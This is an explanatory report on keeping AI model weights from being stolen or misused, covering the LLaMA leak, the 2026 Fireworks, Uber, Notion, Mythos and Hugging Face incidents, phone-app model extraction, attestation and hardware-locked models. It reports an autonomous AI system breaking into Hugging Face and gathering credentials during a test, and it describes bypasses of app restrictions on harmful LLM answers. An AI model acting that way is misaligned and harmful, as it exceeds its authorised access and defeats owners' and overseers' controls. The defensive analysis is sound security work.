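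About a week later, someone shared the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Everyone who downloads a torrent can also send pieces of it to others, so there was no central server for Meta to switch off. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this didn't remove the ones already on people's computers.

The public accounts don't establish who leaked the files. The leaker could have been an approved researcher, a colleague with access to the same disk, or someone who had lied on the application. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process. But once an approved recipient had the files, Meta's download service couldn't control who else received them.

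Better screening would probably have lowered the risk without removing it. Suppose Meta approved 1,000 people and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If better screening halved each person's chance, the chance of a leak would still be 39%. Approving only 100 people at the original risk would reduce it to about 10%, but would exclude most of the researchers.

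A certificate or a key in a security chip would not have stopped an approved researcher from leaking the weights. Giving each recipient a slightly different version of the weights might have helped Meta trace the leak and discouraged people from leaking. Encrypting the model and releasing the key only to checked machines could have made copying much harder. But researchers could then have run only programs that Meta had approved, and many of them wanted the weights to experiment freely.

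### Fireworks AI: two intrusions in October 2026

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies, mainly models whose weights are public, and lets customers train their own versions. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company has more than 10,000 customers. A company like this may hold its customers' training data, private weights and credentials for their other systems.

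On October 6, Fireworks found that an outsider was using its internal credentials, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which summarises the company's two security bulletins. The intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and programmers often put passwords in them. The ones the intruder reached included API keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks. At that point, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or training data, or the questions and answers passing through its service.

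The second intrusion came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Hackers attacked the company on October 23. The next day, an intruder used it to reach the machines and ran what Fireworks, quoted by Greig, called "an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* ("Fireworks AI updates its security incident notice"; 杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day. Fireworks said it had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25.

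On November 9, Fireworks revised its description of the incident to say that the intruders had obtained account and billing information. It said they had also obtained secrets (such as passwords and keys), datasets and incomplete model weights belonging to a limited set of customers. Fireworks doesn't store payment card numbers, so the intruders didn't get those.

The reports differ on which intrusion exposed the weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, links the weights to the early October intrusion. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the second intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. 杨 lists the weights among the data taken in October but doesn't say on which of the two dates they were taken. 杨 does say that the second intrusion caused the wider leak.

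### What "incomplete model weights" could mean

The phrase might mean that the intruders got only parts of a finished model, and those parts wouldn't run the way the whole model did.

It could also mean weights from a training run that hadn't finished. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, calls them "unfinished", which fits this reading better. A checkpoint saved at 90% of a training run is a whole model and may work almost as well as the final version, so this would be a more serious loss.

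A third possibility is that an intruder takes only an adapter, which is incomplete by itself. Many customers adapt public models, and in that case the intruder could easily download the original model and combine the two.

Fireworks' public statements don't establish which reading is right, how many customers lost weights, or whether anyone has run those weights. The case is therefore evidence that outsiders got access to private model artefacts, but not that they stole a complete, working model.

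### Which controls might have stopped the intruders

David noted on November 15 that Fireworks still hadn't said how its internal credentials were first compromised. The controls are hard to judge without knowing this, because proof of possession would probably have stopped an intruder who had copied a token, but not one working from a machine at Fireworks.

Tighter permissions would probably have reduced the damage either way. According to 杨, Fireworks removed excess high-level privileges during its clean-up, which suggests that some accounts had more access than they needed. Fireworks could also have given each evaluation job a credential that expired when the job ended, so that a thief who read an old job's settings couldn't have used the credential.

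In the second intrusion, the intruder came in through the company that hosted the machines. A stronger login for Fireworks' employees would probably have done little to stop someone who already controlled the host. With trusted execution environments, a key broker could have withheld a model's key from the unauthorised workload.

This would be awkward on development machines, because the broker would also refuse the new and altered programs that engineers run there all day. It might have been more practical to keep customers' weights and data off those machines and let engineers test with public models and made-up records.

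Fireworks linked the early October intrusion to a criminal group that resells access to AI models. Claims Journal reported that Fireworks had not said who was behind the later intrusion. If the group mainly wanted to sell access, the customers' weights may have been secondary.

### How the breach reached Uber

*Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Uber told Iowa's attorney general that an outsider had used a supplier's credentials to read Uber's data on October 7. The data was in cloud storage that Uber had set up for that supplier's work. The files included images of driving licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The breach affected 149,346 people.

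Uber's notice didn't name the supplier. Stan, citing TechCrunch, reported that Uber had confirmed it was Fireworks, but two days later Delgado (2026), in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*, wrote that Uber had not confirmed this. The dates are consistent with Fireworks being the supplier. If it was, the outsider read Uber's data one day after Fireworks noticed the misuse. In that case, Fireworks might have protected the data by cancelling every exposed credential on October 6, assuming it already knew which ones to cancel. Uber heard about the breach on October 9 and cut its connections to the supplier.

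Delgado quotes Uber as saying that its cloud security team received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials". As with a stolen download token, a warning could only have come from the circumstances of the request.

An alarm based on volume might have detected the theft, depending on how many licences the supplier normally handled. Reading all 149,346 people's records in one day would have been about 150 times the usual amount if the supplier normally read 1,000 a day, but only about 1.5 times if it normally read 100,000. Uber could also have accepted the credentials only from the supplier's own network.

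Uber had at least kept this supplier's access separate, since the credentials gave no access to Uber's other systems. Deleting each licence image as soon as the supplier had processed it would have left less to steal. Uber said in its notice of November 10 that it hadn't identified any misuse of the data, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters story.

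### Cursor and Notion

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to storage containing records of what its AI coding agents did. David reports that an intruder used this key and found other credentials that nobody had removed from the records. Those credentials led to a tampered version of an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. Cursor's add-on marketplace distributed the tampered version for about 11 hours on October 29.

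A key with narrower access might have protected some of the records, but not the rest. Removing passwords before storing the records would probably have kept the attack from going further. Checking the add-on against its publisher's signature could also have detected the change, unless the intruder also had the signing key.

Intruders accessed some users' conversations with the AI assistant made by Notion, a company that sells software for notes and documents. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks on November 4. Fireworks warned on November 6 that customer data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed the final set of affected data, which included real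 conversations.

Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and in most of these only the text of a conversation could show who had written it. Users might have typed names or passwords into the chat, so Notion told affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted there. Deleting the data on November 4 prevented later access but couldn't remove any copies already taken.

Fireworks had said there was no evidence that questions and answers passing through its service had leaked, and 杨 reports that the service doesn't retain them by default. Neither statement necessarily conflicts with Notion's account, because Notion had also used Fireworks to sort conversations for a feature called Insights, and the exposed transcripts came from that work. A policy of not retaining live questions and answers may not protect the same text when a customer supplies it as a dataset.

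These incidents all followed the misuse that Fireworks found on October 6, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them. The incidents also don't show that anyone stole weights from Uber, Cursor or Notion. They are relevant to model files because the same kind of supplier credential may protect a customer's private model.

### Claude Mythos Preview: use without a download

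Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, mainly because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had also been using it. They reportedly used the access of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named other models' locations.

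The group used the model without authorisation, but nobody reported that the weights were downloaded. Closing the access would therefore leave the group with no model to run.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, and that it had no evidence the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. Most of the public detail came from an unnamed source, so it remains uncertain how much the group used the model and exactly which check the group passed.

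If the report is right, the contractor's access was genuine but included a model the work didn't require. A rule listing the models each contractor could use would probably have stopped the group even after it guessed the model's location. Hiding an address offers little protection because anyone who finds it can use it, and addresses with names that follow a pattern are easier to find.

A hardware key might not have helped, since someone with legitimate access could have used it for the group. Limits on outgoing data would not have prevented this kind of use, but they could have prevented a much worse outcome if the group had reached the files.

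### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had found no tampering with public models but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI (2026) later said that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities.

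Finding no tampering doesn't rule out copying. Copying could matter a great deal for private models, but it hardly matters for public ones, which anyone may download. Hugging Face didn't say in its initial disclosure whether any private models had been exposed.

Narrower, shorter-lived service credentials would probably have limited how far the intruder could go. Stricter identity checks on ordinary customers would have helped much less, because the intruder got in through a flaw in Hugging Face's systems and then collected credentials there.

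### Why public cases are a biased sample

Uber's breach became public in such detail partly because it involved driving licences. American states require companies to report many losses of personal data, and some publish the notices. A file of weights doesn't normally contain anyone's licence or home address, so its theft may not trigger the same notices. That may be why the public knows exactly how many people were affected at Uber but not how many model files were affected at Fireworks.

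Some thefts are easier to notice than others. Someone who posts a model on 4chan makes the theft public, and criminals who resell access to a model leave the victim with a large bill. But a spy or competitor who copies the weights has good reason to keep the theft secret.

The record of known thefts could be distorted if open thefts are discovered more often than secret ones. Suppose thieves copy 20 models in a year, ten openly and ten in secret. If nine of the open thefts and one of the secret ones become known, open thefts will make up 90% of known cases but only half of all cases. A security team that planned around the known cases would spend too little on preventing secret theft.

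Early accounts can also be badly incomplete. On November 15, Stan could find state notices covering 7,870 people affected by the Uber breach. Two days later the known total was 149,346, about 19 times as many. Fireworks also first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, then disclosed the incomplete weights a month later. Both statements may have been accurate when made, since investigators learn more as they work through the logs.

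Successful checks are seldom reported. If a developer's system refuses 10,000 forged requests and wrongly accepts one, outsiders may hear only about the one. The cases can therefore show some of the ways a check can fail, but not how often checks fail or which control works best on average.

In the table below, the last column is inference throughout.

| Case | What the checks protected | Identity checked | What outsiders obtained | What is unknown | What might have helped, and what probably wouldn't |
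|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights meant for approved researchers | The applicant and their workplace | Complete weights | Who leaked them | Might: encrypted weights that run only on checked machines. Wouldn't: a stronger login |
| Fireworks AI, found October 6 | Customers' accounts and stored credentials | Holder of Fireworks' internal credentials | Account data, secrets, datasets and, in Bloomberg's account, incomplete weights | How the credentials were first compromised | Might: narrower permissions and credentials that expire with each job. Wouldn't: proof of possession, if the intruder worked from Fireworks' own machine |
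| Fireworks AI, October 24 | Development machines at a cloud company | Not disclosed | More customer data, possibly including weights | Who did it and which customers' files they took | Might: keeping customers' files off development machines. Wouldn't: a stronger login for employees |
| Uber, October 7 | Driving licence data in cloud storage | The supplier's credentials | Data on 149,346 people, with no reported loss of weights | How the intruder got the credentials | Might: faster cancellation and a limit on volume. Wouldn't: alerts only for failed logins |
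| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Reportedly, a contractor's access | Answers from the model, with no reported download of weights | How much they used it and which check they passed | Might: a list of permitted models for each contractor. Wouldn't: a hidden address |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal systems and data | Service credentials, after a break-in through a software flaw | Internal datasets and several credentials | Whether it affected private customer data, as of the first disclosure | Might: narrower service credentials. Wouldn't: stricter customer logins |

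## Models downloaded by phones and apps

In most of the incidents above, an outsider had to get past a check to reach a model, but phone apps often give their models to anyone who installs them. Suppose the hospital's developer also makes a dictation app for doctors. The app runs a 3 GB language model on the phone, so patients' details stay there and the app works without a signal. Anyone who can get the app, doctor or not, gets a copy of the model when they install it.

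### Inside the app or fetched later

The developer can include the model in the app's installation package, which the app store delivers. The store may check the customer's account and payment, but anyone who has the package can unpack it and look for the model. Alternatively, the app can download the model from the developer's server when it first runs. A 3 GB model takes four minutes to download at 100 megabits per second.

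*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) explains that downloading the model after the app is installed keeps the app package small and lets a developer replace the model without updating the app. Google's Firebase and Apple's Core ML, two toolkits for app developers, support this. The developer's server can also refuse a download request. Whether the model comes with the app or is downloaded later, the file ends up on a phone that the developer does not own.

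Phone makers can also ship models with the operating system. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a November census of such models, reports that Apple devices contain hundreds of them, for tasks such as sorting text messages and analysing photos. The models are in an undocumented format and scattered across private folders. Extracting them automatically requires either a firmware image or a jailbroken phone (one with Apple's restrictions removed). The researchers got many of the models from Apple's firmware archives, which carry a signature that proves their origin but doesn't hide their contents.

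### What researchers found in app stores

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Their program looked for model files and measured how random the bytes in each file were, because an encrypted file looks almost perfectly random. They set the threshold for encryption at 7.99 on a scale where 8 is perfectly random. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Of the 1,468 apps that contained models, 602 (41%) left them unencrypted, so anyone could copy them from the installation package.

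Apps that download models later were harder to count. Sun and colleagues looked for apps that contained machine-learning software but no model, and found 109. This figure is rough because it leaves out apps that come with one model and later download a better one, and it may include apps with leftover software that they never use.

Encryption didn't protect models well, because an app has to decrypt a model before using it. Sun and colleagues chose 82 apps that seemed to contain encrypted models and ran them on their own phones. They got the machine-learning feature to work in 29 apps and recovered the decrypted model from memory in 18 of those. (The paper gives this rate as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%.) App developers often buy models from the same few suppliers, so those 18 models turned up in 347 apps. The test provides little evidence about the other 53 apps, some of which wouldn't run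 without a local phone number or bank account.

The researchers warned 12 large vendors, and five replied. Two of the five said they had no practical way to protect their models.

In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched 62,583 apps for models to test whether doctored inputs could fool them. They found 245 distinct on-device models in 568 apps. Developers had left 177 (72%) unprotected. The researchers overcame the protection on another 60, and the remaining 8 used closed formats. The 60 include only models that the researchers recovered, so this figure can't be used to calculate a success rate against protected models.

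The 72% is a share of distinct models, whereas the 41% in the earlier study is a share of apps. When Sun and colleagues counted distinct models, about three quarters were unprotected, so the two studies roughly agree.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews research published up to December 2025, including two large studies from 2024. In one, researchers extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. In the other, researchers used a program called DeMistify and could reuse models from 1,250 of the 1,511 leading apps they tested (83%). DeMistify runs the parts of an app that the model needs, so an outsider could often use the model despite encryption or a licence check.

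Such results call for some caution, because the study of 200,000 apps also found that the more advanced attacks, such as reading models from memory, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

Of the 61 papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected, 44 propose defences and 17 describe attacks. About half of the defences aim to prevent model theft. But few of the proposed defences seem to have reached ordinary apps. In July 2026, Huang, Zheng and colleagues reviewed the security of AI on phones in *SoK* (a different paper from the web-tracking review of the same title mentioned earlier). They conclude that phones still lack a widely adopted way for developers to run models in protected hardware. They also consider theft one of the more practical attacks on these models, because thieves can work on their own phones for as long as they like.

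### A secret in every copy of the app

A developer might try to protect model downloads by putting an API key in the app and refusing requests without it. Every copy of the app contains the same key, so a request with the key shows only that the sender has had access to a copy, and anyone can get one from the store. Changing the key doesn't help for long, because the developer has to send out the new one in the next update.

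Proof of possession doesn't help if every copy of the app contains the same private key, because any phone with the app can produce a valid signature. Each phone needs its own key, and the server needs evidence that the key belongs to a real phone running the real app.

Licences have the same weakness. Some companies sell ready-made models for tasks such as face recognition, and their software checks a licence before it decrypts the model. Sun and colleagues found that app developers usually shipped the licence file inside the app without protecting it. They also found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence, including one that 12 companies shared, and suspected much of this was illegal. One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline, so copying one could save a company a lot of money. If each phone has to confirm the licence online,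 the supplier can at least count the phones.

Poor checks inside apps also expose models that run on servers. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) tested 181 Android apps that use language models and got around at least one restriction in 127 of them (70%). These included limits on free questions, on the topics a model would discuss and on harmful answers. Most of the models ran on servers, so the bypasses mainly allowed unauthorised queries, not theft of model files. But a server that relied on the same kind of check before sending a model file would be just as exposed.

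Many of the checks failed because they ran on the phone, where the owner can change them. Of the 68 apps that limited the length of a question, 63 enforced the limit only in the app's text box. The other five checked the length on the server, and the researchers couldn't bypass those checks. The researchers also bypassed the payment limits in 95 of 115 apps, in some cases because the phone kept count of the free questions.

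Hiding the check in complicated code didn't necessarily help. Twenty-five apps encrypted requests or generated tokens in a way that would have taken a lot of work to imitate. For 11 of them, the researchers got the app's own code to produce valid requests instead.

Ibrahim and colleagues then built a program to look for such flaws and ran it on 2,950 apps. It gained unrestricted use of the language model in 120 of them. That is only 4%, but the program often failed to reach the app's chat screen. When the researchers opened that screen by hand in 40 of the apps where the program had failed, the program succeeded in 18.

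Some developers had hard-coded keys because they copied sample code. All 22 keyboard apps that used a toolkit called Tappa contained a hard-coded key, as Tappa's own example did. Developers often didn't realise that the key also gave access to a language model.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that developers keep the keys and enforce the limits on their own servers. An app would then send its requests to the developer's server, which would pass on only those it approves. The server still needs a way to identify which requests come from the real app.

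### App Attest, Play Integrity and key attestation

Apple and Google both offer ways to check this. Apple's is called App Attest, and for the dictation app it would work as follows:

1. When the app first runs, the iPhone creates a key pair in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. The private key never leaves it.
2. The developer's server sends a nonce.
3. The phone asks Apple to certify the new key. Apple returns a certificate that covers the nonce and identifies the app and its developer.
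4. The server checks Apple's signature, the nonce and the app's identity, and stores the public key.
5. When the app later asks for the model, it signs the request with the private key. The signed data includes a counter that goes up each time, so the server can reject an old request.

Play Integrity, for Android, gives the developer's server a verdict from Google. The app requests the verdict with either a nonce or a hash of the request it is about to make. Google returns the verdict encrypted, and the app passes it to the server. The verdict covers whether the app matches a version that Google Play recognises, whether the user got it from Google Play, and how far Google trusts the phone. Since 2025, a phone with a recent version of Android has needed a security update from the past year to get the highest rating.

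Android's key attestation lets the developer examine evidence from the phone's hardware without asking Google for a verdict each time. The phone makes a key in protected hardware and produces a chain of certificates that leads to a Google root certificate. The new key's certificate contains the server's nonce, describes the phone's startup software and security updates, and names the app that asked for the key.

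| | App Attest | Play Integrity | Key attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server learns about the app | Its identifier and its developer | Whether Google Play recognises this version, and whether the user got it there | Its name and the developer's signing certificate, as reported by Android |
| What the server learns about the phone | It is a genuine Apple device | Google's rating of how trustworthy it is | Where the key is stored, whether the phone started verified software, and how recent its updates are |
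| What prevents reuse of an old answer | A nonce, then a rising counter | A nonce or a hash of the request | A nonce, then fresh signatures with the key |

The server can use this evidence to refuse replayed requests, copied credentials and requests from altered apps. Someone who alters the app has to re-sign it with a different developer key, so the app's identity no longer matches. If someone has unlocked an Android phone to install a modified operating system, key attestation should report that the phone is unlocked, and Play Integrity should give it a lower rating.

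The developer's server has to read Google's verdict and decide whether to continue. If the app did this, someone could alter it to ignore the verdict. The server also shouldn't reply with an ordinary signed link, because the link would work on a laptop too.

None of the three methods identifies the user as a doctor at the hospital, so the app still needs a login. The methods can also miss a compromised phone. App Attest doesn't reliably detect jailbreaks, and key attestation, like a server's attestation report, may miss changes made after startup. Some modified Android phones have passed as genuine by using attestation keys leaked from other devices. Google publishes a list of revoked keys.

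Strict checks also shut out legitimate users, such as a doctor whose old phone no longer gets security updates. Play Integrity is of little use in China, where most phones don't have Google's services. Sun and colleagues found models in 1,468 apps, 1,290 of which came from Chinese stores.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend Play Integrity as an extra protection but warn against relying on it alone. They skipped 11 apps that checked for tampering or modified phones, so their results don't show how well such checks work.

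### When the phone's owner wants the model

A dishonest doctor with a genuine phone and the real app can pass all of these checks. The server will send the model, and the doctor can then try to copy it from the phone. If a million people install the app, the developer loses control of the model as soon as one of them copies and shares it.

Sun and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a competitor could save about $772,000 in development costs by copying a typical app's model. Most of that amount was a year's salary for five engineers.

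To keep a model from its owner, a phone has to run the model where the owner can't read it. Most phones have processors with Arm TrustZone, a kind of trusted execution environment. TrustZone divides the phone into a "normal world", which runs the usual operating system and apps, and a "secure world" that the normal world can't read. Phone makers use the secure world mainly for small jobs, such as managing keys. The largest recovered model that Sun and colleagues listed was 20 MB, but a language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 8 GB even at 1 byte per parameter, which is half the memory of a 16 GB phone.

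In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the delays when a simple design runs such a model in the secure world. Setting aside 8 GB permanently would leave too little memory for other apps, so the phone has to free it each time. TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken stretches of memory, and other apps' data may be in the way. Moving this data, loading the model and decrypting it added up to 11.6 seconds before the model could start. The secure world couldn't use the phone's neural processor (a chip for AI calculations), so the model then took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt, and the user would wait almost three minutes for the first word.

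TZ-LLM shortens this wait by letting the phone start calculating with a model's first layer while it loads and decrypts the next. This works because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order. TZ-LLM also lets the secure world temporarily use the neural processor. Wang and colleagues moved only about 1,000 lines of the software that controls this chip into the secure world and left jobs such as scheduling to the normal world. Moving all of it would have added about 60,000 lines, any of which might contain a flaw.

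The TZ-LLM tests used models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. In tests based on real tasks, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that also loaded the model from storage. If the unprotected system took 5 seconds, the largest delay would add 1.4 seconds. After the first token, TZ-LLM wrote its answers 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. TZ-LLM took much longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that kept the whole model in memory, especially for short prompts, but few phones could spare that much memory all day.

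*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses the memory problem by protecting small pages that don't need to be next to each other. The normal operating system can allocate these pages and request them back, but it can't read them while the model is using them. Getting 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for a single continuous block.

Wang and colleagues had decided against protecting memory by the page. In their tests, it slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and by up to 9.8% while the protection was on. It also doesn't stop other chips in the phone from reading the memory directly. FlexServe blocks those chips separately and turns the protection off when the model has been idle for a while. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary apps kept 97.2% of normal performance while FlexServe was running.

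On average, FlexServe produced the first token 10.05 times as fast as a simple TrustZone design and 2.44 times as fast as an improved one. The improved design was much like TZ-LLM, but not identical to it, in that it loaded and calculated at the same time and used the neural processor. These speedups can't be compared with TZ-LLM's 5.2% to 28.3% delay, because they are relative to other protected systems and the delay is relative to an unprotected one. The two systems' writing speeds are easier to compare, since FlexServe wrote 3.0% slower on average than an unprotected system. Both teams used development boards with 16 GB of memory rather than phones.

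Both systems are meant to protect the weights even if an attacker takes over the phone's normal operating system. TZ-LLM explicitly treats a curious owner as a possible attacker. FlexServe assumes that the phone starts with an unmodified operating system and that the attacker breaks in later. Some Android phones let their owners replace the operating system, so a developer would want to use key attestation to check how the phone started before sending the model's key.

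Neither system is designed to stop physical attacks, although the owner can open the phone. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who can read the memory chips directly may find the decrypted weights there. This would take more skill than copying a file. Wang and colleagues expect future phone hardware to encrypt memory, which would make the attack harder still. The teams also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. TZ-LLM exposes to the normal operating system how much memory each part of the model needs, which might reveal the model's structure but not its weights.

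For now, the developer of the dictation app probably couldn't use either system. The part of FlexServe that runs the model needs the phone maker's signature before it can start in the secure world, so an app developer can't just include it in a download. Phone makers could offer a shared protected service that runs any developer's encrypted model. Until they do, a developer that can't risk having its model stolen should keep it on a server, even though the doctors will then need a signal to dictate their notes.

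## Models that work only for an authorised device or user

A phone's owner can often copy a model out of memory, and so can the hospital's administrator unless the server's hardware hides the weights. Several research groups have tried to limit the damage by making the copied model give wrong answers on any other device, or to anyone without a secret.

### Watermarks help after a theft

The more common response to copying is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the owner builds into a model's weights or its answers. If a rival sells a suspiciously similar model, the owner can look for the pattern and use it as evidence. A developer that gives each customer a different pattern can also work out whose copy leaked.

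*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a watermark doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen model without restriction, and that the owner checks for the mark only after becoming suspicious. A thief can also dispute the evidence by adding a second watermark and claiming to own the model, as Xu, Cui and Chang describe in *CHIP* (2025).

Some watermarks are meant to survive distillation. *PDF* (2026) slightly alters a model's outputs using a device's hardware fingerprint, so that a model trained on those outputs picks up the mark. The tests used small image collections and simulated fingerprints. This method, too, is meant to trace a theft after it has happened.

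### Weights scrambled with a hardware key

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, proposed storing a model in a scrambled form that only the chosen hardware can unscramble. If W is the weights, f is the device's fingerprint and T is the scrambling method, the developer distributes

W′ = T(W, f)

and the device measures its own fingerprint and computes

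W = T⁻¹(W′, f).

A device with a different fingerprint, g, computes T⁻¹(W′, g) instead, and the result doesn't work as a model.

The simplest version shuffles the weights. Suppose the weights are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9, and the fingerprint gives the order third, first, second. The developer stores 0.9, 0.2, −0.5, and the authorised device restores the original order.

Another version hashes the fingerprint and uses the result as an AES key. Decrypting with the wrong key gives evenly spread values, whereas real weights usually follow roughly a bell curve, so a thief can quickly reject a wrong guess. The third version removes this clue. Before encrypting, the developer replaces each weight w with F(w), the share of weights that are smaller than w, which spreads the values evenly. The device reverses this step after decryption. A wrong key then gives plausible weights too, so the thief has to run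 the model to find out whether they work.

Clifford and colleagues tested all three versions on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy was 95.4% with the right fingerprint, the same as the original model's, and 10% with a wrong one, the same as random guessing.

Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds each time the model loaded and didn't slow the model down afterwards. ResNet-18 has a little over 10 million weights. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same unoptimised code would need roughly half an hour to five hours for the hospital's model, which has 70 billion. Faster code could presumably cut this a lot, since ordinary encryption software routinely handles files of that size.

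### How unpredictable the fingerprints are

The strength of this lock depends on the fingerprint's entropy, which measures how hard the fingerprint is to guess. A fingerprint with b bits of entropy is as hard to guess as one of 2ᵇ equally likely values.

| Fingerprint | Reported entropy | Which devices share it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly | At most 20 bits | GPUs built on the same chip design |
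| Rounding errors in calculations | In theory, at most 2 bits for each convolution (a standard step in image networks) | GPUs of the same model with the same software version |
| Start-up state of a chip's memory | More than 256 bits, according to earlier research | None, if the developer ties it to one chip |

Twenty bits allow about a million values. At the speeds measured on the small test model, one processor could try them all in 3.6 days against plain AES, 16 days against the disguised version and 33 days against shuffling. No realistic number of processors could try every 256-bit value.

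A rival hospital with the same model of GPU would get the same clock fingerprint, so it wouldn't need to guess it. In the tests, an RTX 3090 and an RTX A6000 gave the same value because both use the same chip design. This lock could stop the AI model from running on a contractor's laptop, but not on another hospital's identical server.

The memory fingerprint is much stronger but less convenient to use. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) reviews 37 ways to get fingerprints from existing hardware using only software. It lists fingerprints taken from a memory chip's start-up state as unavailable while the device is running, so the hospital's server would have to derive its key as it boots. Fingerprints based on rounding errors have another problem, because a software update can change them and lock the hospital out.

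Clifford and colleagues designed these locks to stop a thief who has the file but not the authorised hardware. They say that none of their methods provides security by itself and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them. The hospital's administrator, who can read the server's memory, has that access. Another advantage of a key broker is that it can refuse the next request for a key, while a fingerprint lock keeps opening as long as the old server works.

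### Locks that only make a model slower or less accurate

Clifford and colleagues also tested "soft" locks, which don't use a key. AI chips differ in which number formats they support and whether they can skip zero weights to save time. A developer can train a model to work well in a form that suits the authorised chip and badly in a form that suits others.

In one test, ResNet-18 scored 93% on CIFAR-10 in its permitted form and about 10% after someone set half its weights to zero. BERT, a small language model from 2018, judged whether film reviews were positive with about 92% accuracy in its permitted form and about 50% in the forbidden one, which is no better than random guessing. The lock failed when the permitted and forbidden forms were two different 8-bit formats. It cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 47% in the permitted format, and switching to the forbidden format lowered accuracy by only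 6 percentage points.

Retraining image models that were locked against the removal of half their weights restored most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data. Models locked against the removal of 5% or 25% of their weights never fully recovered. Adding random noise to the weights, which takes much less computation than retraining, restored a lot of accuracy in some cases and almost none in others.

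A thief can also avoid the forbidden form and accept a slower model. In one test on OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, imitating the missing hardware features in software roughly halved the speed, from 4,692 tokens per second to 2,468. A model that runs at half speed would still be well worth stealing, though the test measured only the slowdown and not a locked model's accuracy.

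### Devices that run only marked models

A device can also refuse to run any model that doesn't carry that device's mark. DeepAttest introduced this approach in 2019, and its designers, Chen, Fu and colleagues, later summarised it in the article *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*.

The device's maker chooses a secret mark f and a secret matrix X, then fine-tunes the model until Xw is close to f, where w stands for some of the model's weights. The device stores both secrets in its trusted execution environment. When the model starts, and at intervals afterwards, the protected program recomputes Xw and stops the model if the result doesn't match f.

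Chen and colleagues tested four image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. Marked models kept their accuracy or improved slightly. The checks added 0.7% to the running time of one ImageNet model and 1.9% to another's, whereas running a whole model inside the trusted execution environment took more than 12 times as long. Marked models passed the checks without errors, and adding enough noise to the weights broke the mark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in the trusted execution environment could reveal the secret mark and let someone forge it.

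*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models too big to fit in a phone's protected memory. It puts a separate mark in each layer. To check a layer, the protected program gives it a stored input and decodes the mark from its output. The program checks a few randomly chosen layers after every 100 tokens.

Suppose a model has M layers, someone has altered t of them, and each check covers k. The probability that r checks all miss the altered layers is

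[C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]ʳ

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of M. For a 36-layer Qwen3 model with four altered layers, one check of four layers misses them 61% of the time, but ten checks all miss them only 0.7% of the time. Ten checks cover an answer, or a conversation, of 1,000 tokens. If only one layer had been altered, ten checks would miss it 31% of the time, so small changes could go undetected for much longer.

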